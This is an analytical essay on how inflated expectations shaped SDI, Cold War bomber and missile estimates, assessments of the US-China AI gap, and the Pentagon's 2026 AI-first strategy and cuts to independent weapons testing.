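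John McCarthy, whose doubts about common sense had applied to both the Japanese and American AI programmes, rejected the critics' case. In a July 1985 letter, he accused scientists who called reliable SDI software impossible of "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI (McCarthy, 1985). Some of these critics were physicists, and Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility did have a political aim, since its founders feared that computers might help start a nuclear war. The charge fits Parnas poorly, because he had built military software and had not previously opposed defence research.

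Parnas also wrote that every member of the panel stood to profit if SDI continued, and that none had built actual battle-management software. Some people had told him privately that the software was impossible but that the programme should continue because it would pay for good research. He replied that the public was paying for a defence, and that an office so committed to promoting SDI could not judge the quality of its research. The panel's financial interests are a reason to check its reasoning carefully, but they do not refute the case for a decentralised design.

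The Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's own technical advisory body, examined the dispute in *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988). It judged that the defence had a significant probability of failing catastrophically in its first real battle. It expected questions about the software's dependability to remain unresolved, and saw little prospect that software engineering would soon improve enough to change this.

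That judgment was not a claim that the software was impossible. It also mattered less for the modest goal of deterrence, because Soviet planners could not be sure that the defence would fail either. But an American president would have needed much stronger evidence that SDI would work before giving up nuclear retaliation for it, and realistic tests were unavailable.

### A deception plan and a real interception

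Congress did have one apparent success to consider, the Army's Homing Overlay Experiment, which hit a mock warhead over the Pacific on its fourth attempt on 10 June 1984. Earlier interceptors had carried nuclear explosives because they could not get close enough to destroy a warhead any other way. *The first 'hit-to-kill' kinetic energy interceptor missile*, an Army history by the SMDC/ARSTRAT Historical Office, describes the collision as the first successful interception of its kind.

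Later allegations that the Army had faked the result raised fears in Congress that SDI rested on a false foundation. *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), GAO's investigation of the test, found that the Army had prepared to make a near miss look like a hit in the first two attempts, in 1983, to mislead the Soviet Union and influence arms control talks. This deception plan did not affect either result, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third attempt. GAO's analysis of the fourth attempt supported the Army's account that the interceptor had guided itself with its own infrared sensor and destroyed the target by colliding with it.

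However, the Pentagon had made the target easier for the sensor to see. GAO considered this reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would work, and concluded that the Pentagon had not misrepresented the interceptor's performance. But the Pentagon did not tell Congress about the enhanced target or the deception plan. A legislator who heard only that the test had succeeded could easily have overestimated how well the interceptor would find a real warhead.

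The Pentagon's plan to deceive Moscow by faking a hit in its missile tests also risked misleading Congress, because American legislators and Soviet officials learned about the tests partly from the same public announcements.

The successful test showed that one interceptor could hit one cooperative target, but distinguishing warheads from decoys remained unsolved. In 1989 a panel of the Army Science Board said there was too little information to tell whether a defence could distinguish them well enough in midcourse. In 1997 and 1998 engineers tested sensors for a later ground-based defence by flying them past a mock warhead and various decoys. Some of the decoys could not be distinguished from the warhead, and the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) found that later interception tests used decoys that were easy to tell apart. Simple targets are sensible in early tests, but the results show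 little about how a defence would perform against an enemy who is trying to make the task difficult.

### What Soviet officials made of SDI

Accounts of SDI have relied almost entirely on American sources, according to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the Soviet side from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry.

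Soviet leaders immediately objected that SDI could help the United States strike first. A defence able to stop 500 warheads would hardly matter against an attack of 10,000. But if an American strike had already destroyed most Soviet missiles, the same defence might stop much of the retaliation. SDI could therefore look threatening even to someone who thought a complete defence was impossible.

Soviet experts doubted the technology. A commission led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that neither side was likely to deploy even prototype beam weapons before about 2000. The Soviet Union had already ended a large laser programme for missile defence in 1978 because the lasers performed too poorly. In the mid-1980s the Pentagon nevertheless warned in its publications that the Soviets might have prototype lasers for missile defence by the end of the decade. Kataev's papers suggest that the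 Pentagon overestimated the Soviet programme.

The Soviet defence industry used SDI to win money despite the experts' scepticism, much as Cooper had used Japan. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large research programmes on missile defence and space weapons. Most of the projects, including the heavy rocket Energiya and the space station Mir, had existed before SDI. Podvig suggests that industry officials grouped them with the response to SDI to get more reliable funding.

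Pressure for quick results led the Soviet Union to build a space weapon that was mostly for show. Soviet industry had planned to launch a demonstration version of its Skif laser satellite by the end of 1987, but the July 1985 decisions called for a flight in 1986, even though the spacecraft would be little more than a mock-up by then. Engineers later added targets and tracking equipment, but officials cancelled most of the experiments because Soviet leaders worried that weapon experiments in orbit would weaken their case against SDI. The spacecraft flew in May 1987 but failed to reach orbit because of a software error in its guidance system.

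By then Soviet planners had turned to cheaper ways of defeating an American defence. They studied faster-burning engines to shorten the boost phase, and missiles that would rotate so that a laser could not heat one spot for long. One proposal would have given a large missile eight second stages, so that the defence would face eight targets from a single launch while the engines were still burning. Other projects aimed to destroy American satellites. Most of these measures relied on proven technology and cost relatively little.

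The Soviet Union approved these countermeasures in 1987 but implemented none of the missile modifications, because SDI was never deployed. If it had been, even a laser that met its original power requirement might have been too weak by the time the Soviets had replaced their missiles.

### Whether SDI helped to end the Cold War

SDI's defenders have a strong argument that does not depend on the defence ever working, which is that SDI pushed Soviet leaders towards concessions by threatening them with a technological contest their country could not afford. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons but withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. He would hardly have done so if he had thought the programme irrelevant. *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* introduces Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, as having always believed that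 the programme played some part in ending the Cold War.

Podvig's documents support a different explanation of Reykjavik. Soviet leaders already wanted to reduce nuclear weapons, but they saw missile defence as an obstacle to doing so safely and were prepared to postpone the reductions until the Americans changed their position. Once they were confident that countermeasures could defeat SDI, they stopped insisting on limits on it, and in 1987 they signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. On this account, SDI delayed agreement and strengthened the Soviet officials who preferred an arms race.

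The evidence that SDI placed an unbearable burden on the Soviet economy is also weak. Military spending did weigh heavily on the economy, but few of the anti-SDI projects were new, and most never went beyond research on paper. Moving resources from military to civilian use became prominent in internal discussions only around 1988, after the leadership had made its main decisions about SDI.

Kataev's papers come mainly from officials who managed weapons and arms control, so they may not record everything that Gorbachev feared. SDI could also have added to a general sense that the Soviet Union was falling behind in technology. Podvig's account is still better supported, because the documents date from the time and the sequence of decisions fits it. If SDI did influence Soviet leaders, it did so through what they expected it to become. That would be a reason to credit Reagan's diplomacy, but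 it would not make Weinberger's forecast of a total defence more accurate.

### What thirty billion dollars bought

The United States had invested about $30 billion in SDI by 1994, according to GAO. The programme deployed no weapons in space and no defence of the United States. After the Soviet threat receded, officials gave it the smaller task of stopping limited attacks, and in 1993 the Pentagon renamed the office that ran it.

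SDI funding paid for useful research on sensors and on interceptors that destroy their targets by colliding with them. The United States began deploying such interceptors in Alaska in 2004 to defend against a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. Supporters can fairly count this system as part of SDI's legacy, though it is much closer to the limited defence some officials privately thought realistic than to the one Reagan described.

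### The present plan

In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a defence against missile attacks by any adversary, now called Golden Dome. In March 2026 its director, General Michael Guetlein, put the cost at $185 billion over ten years. In May the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that fully carried out the order, but the Pentagon had refused to brief it on the design, so the two figures may describe different systems. The first large tests, one of them in June, concentrated on software and on links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). In August Guetlein announced that 12 contractors developing interceptors for use in orbit had passed ground tests, and that flight tests would begin in 2027. On 17 September he set a narrower aim for 2028, to use existing systems against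 attacks by rogue states or surprise strikes on national leaders, with newer technology to follow by 2035 (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, 2026). On 15 October *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) rejected the project on technical and financial grounds. In mid-November Senate appropriators proposed $9.4 billion in additional funding and asked for an independent cost estimate, while the programme's deputy director said that delays in passing a budget were not a concern (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). On 23 November the White House asked Congress to include $5 billion in the stopgap budget that would follow the current one, which expires on 11 December, and warned that Golden Dome could not otherwise continue production (Smith, *White House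 Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR*, 2026).

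## How inflated expectations distort estimates of a rival's AI

In the 1950s, American intelligence agencies predicted how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union would build. The real numbers are now known, so these forecasts are a good precedent for judging estimates of a rival's AI. DARPA's leaders exaggerated the capabilities of Japan's computers in 1983, but they never made a forecast that historians could check against a count.

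### The bomber gap

At a 1955 air display, the Soviet Union apparently flew the same ten M-4 Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations, giving the impression of at least 20 aircraft. Because an air force can never fly its whole fleet at once, American analysts could assume there were up to 40. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of the agency's early estimates, says the ten were probably every Bison built by then, so two reasonable-looking inferences could have made the fleet seem four times its real size.

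The analysts then had to forecast production with very little evidence, so they relied on what they thought Soviet leaders would want. In a 1956 estimate, they reasoned that the Soviets would consider it essential to be able to attack American nuclear forces, would have to rely mainly on aircraft for several years, and would therefore build many long-range bombers. They also warned that the Soviets might concentrate on missiles instead, which is what happened. But a warning like this is easily lost when people quote only the numbers.

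Estimates from 1955 to 1957 projected 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 configured as tankers.

Secrecy first caused the overestimate of Soviet bombers and then slowed its correction. In July 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases and found no Bison bombers. The photographs allowed the White House to refuse the Air Force's requests for extra B-52s. But when the CIA issued new Bison production figures that November, it could not reveal their source, and the public controversy continued, according to *Metz, France*, a museum's account of the flights. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by a White House aide, compares two forecasts of Soviet heavy bombers and tankers for 1960. The 1957 estimate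 was 400 to 600, and the 1958 estimate was 100 to 200.

### The missile gap

By then Americans were worried about missiles. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. In December, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961, but it had only four at that point.

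The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) includes a February 1961 note by Sherman Kent, who ran the agency's estimates office. Kent explained that analysts knew a good deal about the Soviet missile's range, accuracy and reliability because the United States could monitor the test range. Their evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". They would have preferred to give no numbers, but felt they had no choice because the missile was so dangerous.

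*Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* is an August 1960 estimate later published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Analysts could not positively identify a single operational launch site, and instead drew up three illustrative Soviet programmes, which would produce 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The Army and Navy favoured the lowest figure, the CIA's director the middle one and the Air Force the highest. Soviet deployment levelled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965.

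The Air Force stood to gain from a high estimate because it operated America's bombers and ICBMs. Greg Thielmann, a former Senate and State Department official, points out in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that Democrats also gained from quoting Air Force figures in the 1960 election, though it is hard to be sure of anyone's motives. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they stood to gain from a low estimate. Their estimate turned out to be the best, but an official could not have known that from their interests alone.

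The agencies also disagreed about how to interpret the failure to find any launch sites. The CIA concluded that the lack of firm evidence did not show that there were no missiles, because it could not watch the whole of the Soviet Union. The Army replied that dismissing negative evidence led to "unrealistic over-estimation". Both arguments are sound, and how much weight to give the failed search depends on how likely it was to find a large programme. Suppose a large and a small programme seem equally likely before a search, and the search would find nothing 95 percent of the time if the programme were small. If it would also miss a large programme 80 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability of a large programme only from 0.50 to 0.46. If it would miss a large programme half the time, the probability falls to 0.34.

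Analysts also deliberately leaned towards the worst case. Garthoff explains that they thought an underestimate might bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean paying for too much insurance. According to Thielmann, the estimates mostly described how many missiles the Soviets *could* deploy, and people compared this with how many the United States *planned* to deploy. That comparison can make two identical countries each appear to be behind. If each could deploy 500 missiles but plans to deploy 100, each will expect to fall 400 behind the other.

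Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the real number mattered less than whether "Americans believed in our power".

Even after the CIA began to doubt its first forecast, its analysts intended to revise it only gradually. In February 1960 they predicted that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961, and they still held roughly that view when John F. Kennedy won the presidency while warning of a missile gap. Satellite photographs helped to resolve the question in 1961, and that September's estimate was only 10 to 25 launchers.

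### The same analysts also guessed too low

The agencies made serious underestimates in the same years. Most of the figures below come from Garthoff.

| Soviet weapon | Forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 700–800 | at most 150, plus about 50 tankers |
| Tanker aircraft | 850 by 1959 | about 70 |
| ICBMs, forecast in 1957 | up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| ICBM launchers, forecast in early 1960 | 140–200 by mid-1961 | 4 |
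| Medium jet bombers | about 700 by 1958 | more than 1,400 by 1960 |
| Launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles | 250 from mid-1961 | 709 by mid-1964 |

The analysts overestimated weapons that could reach the United States and underestimated those aimed at Europe and Asia. Garthoff attributes much of this to "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming a rival shares one's own priorities. Americans cared most about attacks on America, but Soviet planners were at least as concerned about the American and allied nuclear forces near their borders. Dividing every estimate by five would have improved the bomber forecast but made the medium-range missile forecast much worse.

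### How much a warning should change an estimate

An official who hears that a rival is ahead should ask how likely the source would be to say so if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much this matters. If *p* is the probability before the report, *a* the chance of hearing the report if the rival leads, and *b* the chance of hearing it if the rival does not, the new probability is

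*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose the official starts with a probability of 0.2 that the rival leads. The report comes from advocates of a new programme, who would report a rival lead with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.80 if it were false. The estimate should rise only to 0.19/(0.19 + 0.64), or 0.23. If the official believes the advocates are candid and uses 0.10 instead of 0.80, the estimate rises to 0.19/(0.19 + 0.08), or 0.70.

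Repetition makes the error worse. The official might read the same warning in a contractor's report, a newspaper and a senator's speech, all based on one briefing. If the official counts these as three independent, candid reports, the estimated probability rises above 0.99. But the second and third add no evidence, so the estimate should stay at 0.23. Even three advocates who had reached their views independently would justify only 0.30.

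An advocate who admits that the rival is *not* ahead provides much better evidence. With the same figures, that admission should lower the estimate from 0.20 to 0.06, because advocates would rarely make it if the rival led.

The 0.80 is hard to choose because nobody publishes a source's bias. The official can check whether the source has ever reported that a rival was behind. The Air Force began objecting in 1960 that the agencies underrated the Soviet drive for military superiority, and it repeated this objection in most estimates on the subject for the next thirty years. It may sometimes have been right, but because it objected almost every time, readers could learn little from its objections about what had changed.

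### How far behind Chinese AI is

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that was better than Americans had expected from China, and commentators quickly called it a "Sputnik moment". AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) compares today's rivalry with the bomber and missile gaps and argues that AI is harder to assess than older weapons. Analysts can count a rival's ships and missiles, but with AI there is little to count beyond its estimated data-centre capacity.

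Analysts can at least test the models that companies release. Most recent measurements compare closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The leading closed models are American and the leading open-weight ones are Chinese, so people often use this comparison to judge the gap between the two countries.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's overall test score. By this measure, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. It had been 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November, so the gap grew by 29 days only because 29 days had passed. Headlines about the gap widening or closing can therefore reflect little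 more than the date of the latest release.

Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of about four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. Another Epoch analysis, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the gap in hacking was six to seven months in October. The best open-weight model on that measure was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

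A lag matters more when AI is improving faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, measured by how long a task a model can complete. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean tasks about 2.8 times as long.

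### What these measurements leave out

All of these figures are for public models, and Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If an American company kept its best model private for four months and a Chinese company released its own at once, a measured gap of three months would mean a real gap of seven. If only the Chinese company kept its model private, the measured gap would be larger than the real one.

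The comparison also conflates whether a model is open with which country it comes from. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further behind than Kimi. The United States therefore trails China in open-weight models while leading overall. A Chinese company that kept its strongest model closed would not appear in these comparisons.

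Public tests may make models that are catching up look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar tasks. The United States also has an advantage in computing power. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

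Above all, none of these tests measures military use. An analyst with test scores for a Chinese model is in much the same position as Kent, who knew how well the Soviet missile flew but not how many were ready to launch. China's armed forces might use a weaker model widely and well, or hardly use a strong one.

Claims about a rival's AI also often come from companies with a stake in the subject. Booz Allen, which sells defence services, published its own index of AI hacking ability, and its report *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that the United States must act now to secure "cyber overmatch". After the Chinese company Moonshot announced an earlier Kimi model, an executive at OpenAI, which competes with free models, said that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape" (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

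Either could still be right, and an official can sometimes check. For example, Booz Allen found that Chinese models have real hacking ability, and a controlled test by Epoch supports that finding. In the test, GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. But the test doesn't show how much the government should spend in response.

A simple claim also spreads further than a careful one. According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), "China will assuredly catch us in AI" reaches more readers than a complicated account of which models suit which tasks. An official may therefore hear the simple claim many times without any new evidence for it.

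### How the gap looks from China

There is little public evidence of what Chinese officials think of American AI, but one commentary suggests that opinion in China can swing as quickly as it does in America. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"), She Zongming (2026) describes widespread doubt during two months when American companies released one leading model after another and Chinese companies issued mostly small, cheap ones. Some people asked whether Chinese AI was finished. An earlier Kimi model had supposedly cut the gap with American models from more than a year to about four months, but many people now thought the gap was growing again. When Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived in October, She Zongming wrote that China was "back".

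This is one writer's view of a public mood, and Chinese military planners may see things very differently. The Soviet record gives some reason to expect exaggeration on both sides. Garthoff finds that the limited evidence suggests Soviet intelligence considerably overestimated Western capabilities and the West's willingness to start a war.

American analysts can also use Chinese documents to correct their assumptions. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Secret projects might not appear among them, but the requests are still better evidence of what China wants than an American planner's guess based on what the planner would want in China's place.

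### How overestimates can drive a race

Garthoff finds that American analysts in the early Cold War almost never considered that Soviet forces might be partly a response to American ones. They treated the threat as fixed, although their estimates influenced American policy, which in turn influenced what the Soviets built.

A small exaggeration on each side can grow as two countries respond to each other. Suppose each starts with 100 units of military AI, overestimates the other by 20 percent, and builds enough to match its estimate. Both have 120 units after one round, 144 after two, and about 249 after five, even though each wanted only to equal the other. If each were content with 80 percent of the other's apparent strength, the same exaggeration would not start a race, because each would need only 96 percent of the other's actual strength (0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96).

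How much AI capability leaders think they need relative to a rival matters as much as how accurately they estimate the rival's. Between 1908 and 1912, Germany launched 59 percent as many capital ships as Britain and remained a serious threat. AI Frontiers argues that leaders would not accept such a ratio in AI, because they think whoever falls behind will lose everything, perhaps permanently. Nobody knows whether AI will work this way, but leaders who believe this have reason to respond to even a small apparent Chinese lead.

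### How overestimates can drive a crisis

Strategic stability exists when no country feels pressure to strike first. To maintain it, nuclear powers rely on second-strike forces, such as missile submarines, that could survive an attack and retaliate. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues that countries confident in their own second-strike forces are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear systems. An inflated view of a rival's AI could weaken that confidence.

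For example, a government might believe that a rival's AI can track all its mobile missile launchers. Horowitz explains that this would be difficult because the rival would have to follow every launcher at once across a large country, send their locations to its weapons and hit them before they moved, while the defender tried to hide them. Finding submarines would take large numbers of quiet underwater sensors and better batteries, as well as better AI. But a government that wrongly believed its forces were exposed might prepare to launch them as soon as it received warning of an attack.

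Leaders might also fear that AI will let a rival win a conventional war before they have time to think. Horowitz warns that this fear could lead them to authorize local commanders to launch nuclear weapons without further orders. If they also trust their own AI too much, they may believe a false alarm from an automated warning system. They would then be more likely to act quickly because of hype about the rival's AI, and less likely to notice a mistake because of hype about their own.

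Horowitz acknowledges there is almost no evidence yet of how AI will affect nuclear stability, and gives good reasons to expect caution. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders want to keep control of nuclear decisions. AI could even improve stability if it detected launches faster and gave leaders more time. He suggests that rivals agree to share information about accidents involving autonomous systems, so that one side does not mistake a malfunction for an attack. Such an agreement would be useful even if neither side could judge the other's AI accurately.

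A rival can be as dangerous when it fears it is losing as when it thinks it is winning. During the missile gap, the Air Force foresaw a crisis but misread its cause. In December 1960 it warned that the Soviet Union might sense an advantage within 24 months and force America to choose between war and backing down. The Cuban missile crisis came 22 months later, but Garthoff finds that it arose from Soviet strategic weakness, and it was the Soviet Union that backed down.

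### The comparison with cyber war

In 1993, two analysts at the American research organisation RAND announced that "cyberwar is coming". In *AI and Cyber*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Tom Johansmeyer argues that fear of AI is following the same course as fear of cyberwar. Forecasts of virtual "bomb craters" influenced policy for decades, he says, but cyber attacks have done little to decide wars, and Russia's cyber attacks in Ukraine had disappointing results. He warns that governments could cause needless escalation if they treat AI as a military threat before they understand it and try to deter it as they would an armed attack.

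Part of his case is now outdated. He noted that discussions of AI attacks relied on words such as "could" and "may", but researchers have since shown that AI can carry out serious attacks. Booz Allen also cites reports that suspected Chinese hackers used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026.

Johansmeyer's argument about effects has held up better. A model that can break into a network does not necessarily give its owner a military advantage. The owner must still turn that access into useful damage, while the defender repairs systems and uses AI too.

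### What it costs to underrate a rival

Americans can also be too confident in their lead. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences, shrank from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. It adds that the Pentagon is building its most advanced systems on American companies' models, so it would lose an advantage if China caught up. An official who assumes a comfortable lead may neglect to protect those models or may adopt them too slowly.

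Elbaum attributes much of China's progress to distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers. If he is right, Chinese companies may find it easier to follow American ones than to overtake them. Moonshot credits its gains to its own technical innovations, and She Zongming notes that Kimi kept improving after American companies strengthened their defences against distillation. Both explanations could be partly true, and both come partly from companies with a stake in the answer.

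Underrating a rival can be worse than overrating it, but officials can allow for this when they decide how much to spend, so analysts do not have to inflate their estimates. Suppose a Chinese lead would cause the United States a loss of 100 units, and a safeguard would prevent the whole loss. At the 0.23 probability from the earlier example, an official should be willing to pay up to 23 units for the safeguard. A safeguard costing 15 would therefore be worth buying, even though China probably does not lead. At the mistaken probability of 0.70, the official would pay up to 70 and might buy a much larger programme than the evidence justifies. If analysts raise the probability to be prudent, and officials then add their own safety margin without knowing this, the country will overspend because the same caution has been counted twice.

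## How inflated expectations affect military AI spending, testing and use

Officials who fear falling behind a rival may spend more and demand less evidence before they use what they buy. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force. His memorandum sets out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

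### What the January 2026 strategy orders

Hegseth created seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each under a single leader who must report progress monthly and have users demonstrate the project within six months. One gives the department's three million staff access to leading commercial AI models. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to attacking a target.

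The department must also deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and Hegseth made this a main criterion for choosing which models to buy. Contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use", so a supplier can't forbid a military use that the law allows. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

Hegseth justifies these orders by arguing that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". In the public text, he doesn't name a rival or estimate a rival's progress, but he assumes that the United States already leads in military use of AI. A country with a lead can use some of it for testing. Some officials believe the American lead in AI is about six months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Three months of testing would cut that lead by half if China did no testing, and by less if it did.

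Hegseth also writes that commercial models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". They are becoming smarter, but Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability has improved much more slowly than capability.

### When delay is the greater risk

According to the memorandum, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth does not define "alignment", which could mean that an AI system does what its users intend or merely that the department's offices agree with one another. He says staff must eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing, certification, contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law.

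Whether delay is more dangerous than a faulty system depends on the system. Suppose a tool brings 2 units of benefit a month and testing it would take three months, so waiting forgoes 6 units of benefit. The tool has a 10 percent chance of a serious fault that testing would catch. If it drafts routine letters and the fault would do 10 units of harm, the expected loss from skipping the test is only 1 unit, and the department should start using the tool at once. If it selects targets and the fault would do 200 units of harm, the expected loss is 20 units, and the department should test first.

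Inflated expectations can reverse the second decision. An official who believes the chance of a fault is 2 percent will estimate the expected loss at 4 units, less than the loss from waiting, and will deploy the targeting tool without testing it.

Hegseth does want evidence from continuous field experiments, with feedback from users within days and criteria to make the experiments robust. Such experiments are good at finding frequent faults and can reveal problems that laboratory tests would miss, but they are much worse at finding rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 uses, a trial of 100 uses has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. Testers would need about 3,000 uses to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

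The strategy's measures of success could also mislead. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use each system and how much it affects their missions. Usage is easy to count, but staff may use a tool heavily because it is convenient or because their commanders expect them to. Its effect on a mission is harder to measure, so managers may rely on the usage figures instead.

### How much money is going into military AI

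In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for the 2027 budget year. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that this included $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and "contested logistics" (moving supplies while an enemy tries to stop them). Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said that combining crewed and uncrewed systems was the future of combat and that the budget "makes it a reality". Even if Congress funded the drones, units would still have to learn to use them well.

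Budget documents show funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which replaced Replicator, growing about 240-fold, from $225.9 million to nearly $54 billion. This overstates the increase, because the new figure combines all the department's work on uncrewed systems, including maintenance and training, a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose. Much of the money would therefore pay for aircraft, boats and spare parts rather than AI. The Pentagon's 2024 request of $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing covers a narrower category, so the growth of military AI spending can't be calculated by comparing the two.

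Most of the group's money also depends on reconciliation, a special budget procedure separate from the annual defence bill. Breaking Defense (2026) describes the department's reliance on it as a bet. Managers who plan for $54 billion and receive much less may have to choose between buying fewer systems and spending less on testing and training, which are less visible.

### Fewer independent testers

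As planned spending grew, Hegseth cut the staff who check whether weapons work. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the testing of major weapons under realistic conditions, independently of the managers who want to buy them. It had 82 civilians and 12 military personnel until May 2025, when Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader (Military Times, 2025). The department expected to save more than $300 million a year, about 0.6 percent of its later request for drones and autonomy.

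The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) gives Hegseth's reasons. An internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. Some of that work may well have been redundant, but the office also lost outside help because the Pentagon ended all the work that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, was doing for it. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* quotes the institute president's letter telling staff about the decision.

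A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The office had stopped overseeing some weapons altogether. According to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, one of them is the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which is meant to replace some Black Hawk helicopters.

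These cuts affected every kind of weapon and came seven months before the AI strategy, so hype about AI did not necessarily cause them. But they make that hype harder to correct because, although the armed services still run their own tests, a service that wants a system has less reason to look for its faults.

### How research calls turn a weakness into a reason for funding

The Pentagon's own research offices have often been frank about AI's weaknesses. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, studied how these offices describe the research they want to fund. They downloaded 46,175 calls for proposals from the US government's grants website, issued between late 2007 and late 2023. Of these, 9,292 came from the Department of Defense, and 7,187 remained after they discarded files that weren't PDFs.

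They built a searchable database and grouped calls with nearly identical titles so they could follow the same programme from year to year. They also used a statistical model to sort passages into 40 topics. These tools helped them choose what to read closely, including three long-running programmes of basic research and a set of DARPA calls that mentioned AI.

Researchers who studied funding calls found a recurring argument that they call the "one small problem" caveat. A call praises a method's success, admits that it does not yet work under realistic conditions, and presents this as the reason to fund more research. For example, a 2021 call praised the "dramatic success" of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, at games such as chess and Go. It then doubted that the method would work on "problems of practical interest" and asked for research to find out.

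This pattern alone does not show that the Pentagon was exaggerating. Research is meant to address known problems, and admitting a weakness is more candid than hiding it. The pattern becomes worrying when officials treat eventual success as certain regardless of the problems, which Widder and colleagues also found. Another passage in the 2021 call predicted, without citing evidence, that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years. The same call acknowledged that deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, offered few guarantees about how a system would behave.

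The prediction now looks correct. By the summer of 2026, senior officials at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, were relying on a commercial AI model to help find and patch weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems. The prediction was unsupported, but critics who dismissed it because AI is fragile would have been wrong.

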